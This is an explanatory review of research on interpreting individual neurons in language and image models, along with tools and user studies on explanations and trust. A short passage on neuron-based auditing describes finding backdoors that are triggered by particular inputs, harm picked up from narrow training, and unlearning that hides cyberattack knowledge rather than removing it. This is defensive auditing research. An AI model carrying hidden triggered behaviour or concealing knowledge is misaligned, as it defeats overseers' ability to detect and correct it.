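A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. If the image contains only a cat, the activations are (1, 0). The check for a cat gives 1, and the checks for a car and a clock give −0.5. A function that turns negative values into zero then removes the car and clock signals. If the image contains a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The checks give about 0.5 for the cat, 0.5 for the car and −1 for the clock, so the network still detects the cat and the car, though more weakly.

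Storing concepts this way works well if few of them occur together, but neither neuron has a job of its own. Neuron 1 is at least partly active for all three concepts. Which concept gets which row is also arbitrary, because the cat and the clock could swap rows without making the network any worse. If real networks worked like this, we would learn almost nothing about what a network was doing from knowing which things activate a neuron.

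Attempts to label neurons in language models seemed to confirm the problem. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, discusses two from 2023. In OpenAI's project to describe every neuron in GPT-2, which Cammarata started, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated the neurons of a very small language model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The paper concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to learned features instead.

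Even a neuron that looks easy to label can be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT and found that a neuron's top-activating examples could suggest different meanings in different datasets. For instance, a neuron's top examples might all be final scores in a collection of sports reports and section numbers in a collection of contracts. Someone who saw only the sports reports would see a clear pattern but mislabel the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) count this among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

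### Cammarata's new reading of the old evidence

Cammarata helped produce the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that researchers, Cammarata included, misread it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. People can often find a common theme in a set of pictures once they look for one, so it would help to test this explanation by showing the network V shapes without cats or cars.

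The main example of a superposition circuit came from 2019, when Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

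A retrained InceptionV1 provides better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added design improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Under superposition, the smallest networks should instead have mixed the most unrelated concepts, because they had the least room.

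This is a strong argument against superposition in these image networks, but it doesn't show that people would interpret their neurons well. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that people were no better at predicting the activations of newer image networks than those of InceptionV1. "Easy to interpret" is a less demanding standard than a correct prediction, so both findings could be true.

#### One main job for 90% of neurons

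Cammarata gives estimates for language models from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The estimates count the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata explains many of the offshoots as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job gradually extends to neighbouring cases during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's top examples would look unrelated to anyone who hadn't watched it develop.

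The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation the auditor is willing to count. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the Titanic, and more weakly to text about other voyages and steam engines. It has a single job if the auditor counts only strong activations, but including weaker ones gives it either several related jobs or one broad job, depending on how the auditor groups the topics. Cammarata acknowledges this, and says the essay includes a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. In some smaller samples that counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

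OpenAI's estimate that 1.7% of neurons are interpretable can't be compared directly with the new estimate of 90%, because OpenAI's project tested a much older model and used a different measure. The new estimate also allows offshoots. Part of the increase could be real, but it's impossible to tell how much from these two numbers.

### Goodfire's neuron atlas

The atlas accompanies a more systematic study. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model with about 35 billion weights. They looked for three possible obstacles to labelling neurons: individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond to too wide a range of inputs, or any description might be too vague to predict their activations.

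Each layer of this model contains many small blocks of neurons called experts. For each word or word fragment, a part of the network called the router selects a few experts to use. The selected experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. At each word or fragment, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

Loss measures how little probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next. If it were 2.00 at first, an increase of 2.9% would take it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right next word would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. This is a small change for such a large removal, but it doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because a neuron that is weak at one word may be among the strongest at the next. An average over many texts could also hide serious damage to a few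 kinds of prompt, as overall accuracy did when Zhou and colleagues removed a scene classifier's bed unit.

#### How many neurons does an answer need?

Sparsity matters to users of an activation viewer because it determines how many neurons they need to look at. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a response to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert, which is always active and which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. This would fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. Choosing the strongest neurons from the shared expert and the other experts together reduces the share to 12%, with the same 2.9% rise in loss.

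The same post measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs at each word to stay within that limit. The table shows the four model families that don't use a mixture of experts.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per word or fragment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
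| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about 20-fold. Nobody can read 286,000 labels for one word of a reply, even if every label is right. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced suggest that a particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons, but finding them requires attribution or intervention as well as labels.

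The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron in that expert will have legal examples whatever it responds to. In two models with experts, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard way to group data by similarity. The neurons looked almost as selective within the new groups, which suggests that the sorting accounts for much of their apparent specialisation. The test didn't include Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word itself.

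#### Sorting a neuron's activations into modes

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's jobs by its connections rather than by the topics that activate it. They traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more effect than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

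This way of counting suits a debugging tool, because two very different texts can count as examples of the same job if the rest of the network uses the neuron the same way for both. But an ordinary user can't check the modes by reading examples.

The findings apply mostly to strong activations, in about the top 3% and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. That 6% is close to the 7.8% of expert activations that the researchers kept in Goodfire's model, but the limitation could be much bigger in other models. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons at a typical word. If descriptions for Gemma were also reliable only in the outer 6% of each neuron's range, nearly three quarters of the activity the model needs (at least 15.5 of the 21.5 percentage points) would fall outside the reliable part.

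#### Testing the descriptions

AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. The researchers then tested how useful each description was for predicting its neuron's behaviour.

In one test, a judge model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. If a "Bible verses" label is too narrow, as it may be for Monitor's neurons, a judge could still easily tell passages with Bible verses from random web pages, and the test would miss the mistake. Passages about religion with no verse numbers, or football results with colons, would be a harder test.

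High accuracy in this test can also be misleading when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge correctly labels 95% of the active passages and 95% of the inactive ones. It will label 95 of the active passages as active, but also 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only 95 of the 590 passages it labels active, or 16%, will be right. A search tool that relied on the descriptions would return mostly false alarms for such a neuron.

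The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the network's predictions worse, then put back activations that a model had predicted word by word from the neuron's description. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could repair. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement could lower it by 8, the predicted activations would lower it by 5.84.

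This measure improves on the correlation that Choi and colleagues used for Monitor's descriptions because it weights each mistake by its effect on the model. A description can still score well if it misses a few activations that have little effect. The 73% would be more informative alongside the result for a cruder replacement, such as the neuron's average activation in the same passages. If that restored 60%, the description would add only 13 percentage points.

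The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments, so they must have understood something about what drives each neuron. But Geirhos and colleagues' proof about feature visualization also applies here, so knowing what activates a neuron most strongly doesn't guarantee good predictions in the middle of its activation range.

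### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap studied polysemantic neurons by what each one contributes to the model's output, rather than by which inputs activate it. A neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the model's running state. Many different inputs can activate the neuron, but it can only add more or less of w, or subtract it if the activation is negative.

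One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It contributes the name "John" when the model names either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but it has one simple job when judged by its effect. The description written for it by Choi and colleagues' program, of the kind Monitor displays, doesn't mention John.

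The sign of the activation matters too. This neuron contributes "John" when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. A tool that listed only the words that w makes more likely would also miss "John".

In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Both results suggest that a viewer should show what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. The 1% figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to a single topic, because the John neuron would pass this test.

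There are also theoretical reasons to expect less superposition in neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that large language models probably do squeeze extra concepts into their running state, where compression is more necessary, but not into their neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more capacity than superposition saved. Linsefors adds that a method for breaking a network into its working parts found fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there were neurons. If that holds for models in general, those layers have enough room without superposition.

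### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

Two other methods from 2026 seem to point the opposite way. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, describe a group of AI agents that break a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings. The agents work in stages:

1. One agent reads the texts that activate the neuron most and lists every plausible cause.
2. Another splits the list into the smallest conditions that someone could test.
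3. A program groups conditions with similar meanings.
4. A final agent rewrites a description for each group, using its score at predicting activations as feedback.

In four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of meanings per neuron ranged from 4.5 to 5.5. The averages for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B were between 2.2 and 2.5. Rewriting the descriptions improved their correlation with the real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. For Llama, the final scores were between 0.39 and 0.52.

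The scores are evidence that separate descriptions can be useful, but the number of meanings is less reliable. The agents deliberately start with every plausible cause and then split them up, which favours a high count. They would probably list "diy" and "do it yourself" separately for the neuron that Cammarata followed. The study's main comparison doesn't check the count either, because both versions of the program use the same groups.

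*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that splits neurons using their weights instead of texts. This avoids the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with datasets. Multiplying a list of weights by the matrix that the model uses to choose words gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. If the neuron has one clear concept, a few words should have extreme scores and the rest should score close to the average.

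Kurtosis measures this pattern. It is the average fourth power of the scores' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If half the words score 1 and half score −1, the kurtosis is 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one word in a hundred scores 10 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 98.

To find one component of a neuron with weights w, the program looks for a list of weights v that makes this quantity as small as possible:

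−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's word scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first part favours a few extreme words. The rest keeps v close to the neuron's weights w, since cos(w, v) is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and λ controls the balance between these parts. The program then hides the words that contributed most and searches again, 50 times in all.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the components, which they call vocabulary channels, on 100 random neurons from each of four layers. A language model wrote 40 texts that matched each channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. The average score ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for components taken from learned features and 0.17 to 0.25 for random ones.

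The researchers also removed single channels from the neurons' weights. This reduced the activations for the matching concept and largely preserved the others, so the channels are separable parts of a neuron. But separable parts can still be related. A neuron for sea travel could have channels for ships, harbours and captains, and Cammarata would count it as having one main job. The number of channels is also a poor measure of the number of jobs, because the program keeps searching for new words whatever the neuron does.

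In ROTATE's direct comparisons, descriptions that combined a neuron's channels won two to three times as often as descriptions written from its top-activating examples, including the type that Monitor uses. The usual labels can therefore leave out much of what a neuron does, even when it has one main job.

### Using neurons to detect, steer and audit

A practical test of a label is whether someone can use it to find a neuron that does what they want. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on each neuron's top-activating passages, its description and the words it adds. Neither method involved training on labelled examples.

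These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A team that already has good labelled data would therefore gain little from switching. The neurons could be useful for a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of. Adding a neuron's w to the running state steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

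The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that models had acquired through extra training. Some of the test models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others had become broadly harmful after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's output that didn't openly mention it. The researchers compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original to find the ones behind the new behaviour.

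This is close to what an engineer would want from an activation viewer, because it starts with an unexplained fault and ends with specific neurons. But the auditor could compare the model with a clean earlier version, which engineers often don't have.

The same approach revealed a problem with unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a test of the models' answers alone could easily miss.

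### Why a correct label may not explain an answer

Some criticism of Cammarata's essay concerns whether describing neurons leads to understanding a model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

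Combinations can make a correct label misleading. Suppose that a network scores film reviews using two neurons, one for praise and one for negation:

score = praise × (1 − 2 × negation)

For "good", the praise neuron is 1 and the negation neuron is 0, so the score is 1. For "not good", both are 1 and the score is −1. Both neurons' labels are accurate, but setting the praise neuron to zero in "not good" raises the score from −1 to 0, so the praise neuron was lowering the score. A user who saw only the list of active neurons would expect it to raise the score.

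Labels may also fail on the prompts people most want to explain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) returns to an original purpose of this research, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Good predictions on ordinary text don't show that a label would hold in such situations. This is the BERT problem again, but harder, because nobody can collect a dataset of situations they haven't thought of.

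Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons a model uses to recall a fact generally represent related concepts, so their labels make sense. But they usually had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong. A correct label on one of these neurons therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on that neuron.

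## ELIA and other tools for people who are not specialists

People who have never studied neural networks find even a correct label or circuit graph hard to read. ELIA, a web application from February 2026, tries to solve this by adding a written explanation to each display. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) present it as a way to include developers, subject experts and policymakers who can't use the specialists' tools. ELIA analyses OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The explanations are written by a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can read both images and text.

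### Three views of "The capital of France is"

The user types a prompt and can open three pages. Eidt and Feldhus demonstrate them with "The capital of France is", which OLMo completes with "Paris".

The attribution page has a heatmap that estimates how much each piece of the prompt influenced each piece of the output. In the example, "France" had the highest score. The page also searches OLMo's training data for documents similar to the prompt, though a similar document isn't necessarily where the model learned the answer.

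The function vector page compares the prompt with 120 kinds of task, such as translating into German. For each task, Eidt and Feldhus ran five example prompts through OLMo and averaged the last layer's activations at the final word or word fragment. The program uses cosine similarity to measure how closely a new prompt's activations match each average. The similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The France prompt scored highly for "next item" and "country capitals".

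That match was partly guaranteed, because "The capital of France is" is also one of the five example prompts for the country capitals task. Even if the five examples had nothing in common, with activations that were equally strong and all at right angles, each would have a similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, to the average of the five. A prompt about a country that wasn't among the examples would have been a fairer demonstration.

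The circuit page draws a graph of learned features, much like Neuronpedia's. According to Eidt and Feldhus, the France graph moves from basic grammar in the early layers to geographical knowledge in the late ones. But their published check of a circuit explanation for this question lists a feature for country capitals in layer 4 and several for "article structures" in layer 21, which doesn't fit that order well. The labels are also very broad. Features for "country-related terms" would presumably be active for Germany too, so they don't explain why the answer was Paris rather than Berlin. ELIA's transcoder has only 512 features per layer, which may be too few to capture more specific concepts.

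Some causal evidence supports the graphs. Removing the features and paths that ELIA picked out changed the probability of OLMo's output much more than removing random ones. But random units are a weak control, as they were for Monitor's Bible neurons.

### Who checks the explanations?

ELIA checks its written explanations in three steps. Qwen first lists the factual claims in the text it wrote. A program then compares claims about numbers with the recorded data. Finally, Qwen judges whether claims the program can't check against the data, such as "early layers handle syntax", are plausible.

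Between 86.8% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of explanation. Attribution heatmaps had the most failures, with 23 of 204 claims rejected. The numerical checks are useful because they would catch an explanation that named the wrong layer or word.

However, the same model, Qwen, wrote the text, chose which claims to check and judged some of them, so it could approve its own mistakes. Eidt and Feldhus reduced this risk with fixed rules and settings that make Qwen's verdicts repeatable, but repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. In the circuit example, Qwen approved several claims because they agreed with general principles about what early or late layers do, and such claims could pass for almost any prompt.

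Even the numerical checks can mark a claim as verified without testing all of it. According to one explanation, the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model answered "Paris". The program marked this as verified because the word's average score was 0.15, which was indeed above the threshold of 0.08, but it did not test what the word did.

### What the ELIA study supports

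Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of whom had novice or intermediate experience with language models. In sessions of about an hour, the students used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Novices scored 0.95 on average, intermediates 0.98 and experts 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus suggest that ELIA made comprehension easier for students at all experience levels.

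The students understood enough to answer the questions, but the test can't separate the groups because almost everyone got almost everything right. Novices averaged 0.95 across nine questions, a loss of less than half a question each. Harder questions might have revealed a large gap.

The correlation doesn't show that experience is irrelevant either. With only 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, and 0.7 would be strong. The averages also rise with experience, as they would if experience helped.

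The paper doesn't show how much the written explanations contributed, because it reports no group that used the displays without them. Students also often relied on the facilitator for context, and someone using ELIA at home wouldn't have one. The students were computer science undergraduates, not lay people, even if they were new to language models.

A more basic problem is that people can understand a display without understanding the model. A student can see that "France" has the highest score on a heatmap without knowing what OLMo would answer if the score were lower. A test of whether students understand the model would ask them to make predictions, such as whether OLMo would still answer "Paris" after someone switched off the features for country names.

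### Learning to use the display

Teaching tools have a related limitation. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser tool that animates how each neuron in an image network gets its value from the layer before. In an observational study, 16 students found that the tool made it easier to understand how these networks work. But a student could follow every multiplication that leads to the answer "espresso" without learning which part of the photograph mattered.

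*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting beginners change a language model's activations. It displays a grid of the words that each layer of the model seems closest to predicting. The user can drag an activation from one prompt's grid to another's and run the model again. For example, moving one activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

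The idea came partly from beginners at a workshop the researchers ran before designing PatchLens. Thirteen philosophy students used a coding notebook to display words like these, and several asked for a way to test whether the model used what they were seeing.

The main study randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, which teaches the parts of a language model. Participants then answered 13 questions about how language models produce text. PatchLens users got 7.44 right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. This difference could be due to chance, but a sizeable advantage for PatchLens is unlikely given these results.

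PatchLens users nevertheless rated their own understanding about as highly as Transformer Explainer users did. Their ratings were higher than their measured accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one for Transformer Explainer users. However, 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, while only 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users did. PatchLens users also reported less mental effort.

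When PatchLens users described their difficulties, they mentioned the controls more often than the subject matter. One user spent a long time dragging activations and doubted that it had ever worked. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people must learn how to use a display before they can learn anything about the model from it.

### ConceptViz and a tool for reading mammograms

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concept the user types, such as "plant", rather than from a prompt. The tool finds learned features in Gemma-2 2B whose descriptions match the concept. One chart compares how strongly a feature responds to each text with how well the text fits the feature's description. In the paper's example, a text that used "plant" to mean a factory activated the feature strongly but fit its description poorly. The feature was responding to the word as well as to vegetation,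 and its description omitted this.

The user can then steer the feature. When the prompt was about walking into a beautiful garden, strengthening the plant feature made the model write more about plants, and suppressing it made the model write less about them. ConceptViz therefore lets users test a label, which ELIA's written explanations don't.

Twelve computer science students tested the tool by looking for a feature related to negative emotions and then exploring a topic of their choice. Their average rating on each question was between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. But all 12 had taken part in language model research and knew something about learned features. The study also had no comprehension test or comparison tool. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not reflect the problems novices would have.

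Radiologists are non-specialists who may know little about neural networks but a great deal about medical images. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (Lu and Perer, 2022) describes a tool that uses this knowledge. Its network classifies small patches of a mammogram as possibly malignant or normal. A radiologist draws around a region that looks important, and the tool finds neurons in the last layer of filters that are strongly active in the same place.

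The tool scores the match with Jaccard similarity, as ChannelExplorer does, but compares areas of the image instead of lists of channels. It highlights neurons that score above 0.2. The radiologist looks at the images that activate each of these neurons most and, if they have something in common, labels the neuron.

The tool uses these labels to produce reports on later patches. One bar chart shows the average activation of the neurons under each label, and another shows how well those neurons overlap with the region the radiologist marked. Users label neurons gradually during normal work, so they don't have to go through hundreds of them first.

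Neither chart measures influence on the network's answer. A tall bar for "mass" means that neurons with that label were active, but the network might have called the patch malignant for another reason. The method may also encourage radiologists to see their own reasoning in the network, since it searches for neurons that match what they already consider important. Lu and Perer did not test the tool with users, and they say it has not yet been extensively evaluated.

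### Predicting a model's answers

A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do, a property researchers call simulatability. The best recent studies tested written explanations or lists of concepts rather than neuron viewers, but they are relevant to any tool meant to help non-specialists.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. Participants then saw GPT-4's own explanation and predicted again. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions over 700 questions. Some of this gain could have come from having a second attempt.

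Explanations worked best when they stated a rule that also answered the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail in an explanation led people to abandon a correct prediction, even though the detail didn't affect GPT-4's next answer.

The gains were much larger when language models replaced the human participants, at roughly 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. A designer who tested a tool only on language models could therefore badly overestimate how much it helps people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that the models can bypass the explanation altogether.

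Fluent writing may not make an explanation much more useful. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), attribution results that a language model had rewritten as fluent text barely improved another model's predictions. Plain templates that quoted the most important sentences helped considerably more. ELIA's designers could compare Qwen's narratives with a short list of the highest-scoring words in the same way.

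### Catching errors

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested displays for networks that first classify each of six named concepts as present or absent, then calculate the answer from those six classifications alone. This guarantees that the concepts on the screen determine the answer, which ordinary neuron viewers can't guarantee.

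In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Those who saw only the network's answer were right 81% of the time, and those who also saw concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request" were right 83% of the time, which was not a significant difference. When the network was wrong, however, the figures were 55% and 68%, a difference that was only just significant.

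In a second experiment, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Seeing the concepts raised accuracy from 73% without any help to 82%, but didn't significantly help people resist the network's errors. In both experiments, some participants could also change the concepts and watch the answer update, though about a third of them never did.

Those who did change concepts mostly chose sensibly. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the network had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found a similar pattern in lay people. So people without training can spot a network's mistakes if the display uses concepts they can check. This is much harder for them in a neuron viewer with thousands of units and uncertain labels.

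### Explanations and unwarranted trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who mostly couldn't check an AI's answers. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems along with the AI's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

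| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Arguments on both sides helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call this the only condition that improved judgments of both right and wrong answers, but summaries also did so in their figures, by a smaller amount. The differences for wrong answers are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 58.0% is only about four judgments.

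People said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the model's own written reasoning. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, without access to the first model's workings. High ratings for a tool like ELIA or ConceptViz are therefore poor evidence that its explanations are faithful.

Experience with AI may matter more than it seemed to in the ELIA study. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation and could then switch. With text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced users. Bar charts misled experienced users more often than text did.

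The evidence is mixed on whether teaching people how models work helps them decide when to trust a model's answers. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limitations didn't stop people from following its wrong advice, and made them ignore more of its good advice. They also cite a two-hour workshop that improved students' judgment of a model's responses.

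### Can an unfaithful view still be useful?

Hong and Roth argue that an explanation can help people anticipate a model's behaviour even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. The same argument applies to neuron viewers. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test emails, and one neuron is active for 40 of those errors and for 60 of the 950 correct results. If the pattern holds for new mail, an office worker who checks only the emails that activate this neuron will find 80% of the errors by reading a tenth of the mail, even if the neuron didn't cause any of them.

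A flag like this is also easy to check, since the user only has to read the email. Similarly, a cluster of unusual activations can lead someone to the tiger photographs mislabelled as "tiger cat" in ImageNet, which anyone can recognise as tigers.

Users can be misled if they treat the flag as an explanation. For example, if the neuron's label is "invoices", the office worker might ask suppliers to stop using the word. This will not help if the filter is blocking the suppliers' web addresses and the neuron happens to be active for the same emails. The flag could also stop working without warning if the suppliers changed how they wrote, so someone would have to keep checking it against new errors.

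*ICON decomposition* (2026) used simulated images, so the researchers knew which concepts affected the network. Methods that scored concepts one at a time overrated those that were merely correlated with the outcome, and stronger correlations led to larger errors. Most viewers that non-specialists can use also present units or concepts one at a time.

Much depends on whether the user can check the explanation independently. Bogani and colleagues' participants could read the email, while most of Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't solve the problem and had to judge the explanation by how convincing it was. A radiologist can compare a bar labelled "mass" with the mammogram, but can't do this when the network relies on a pattern that people can't see.
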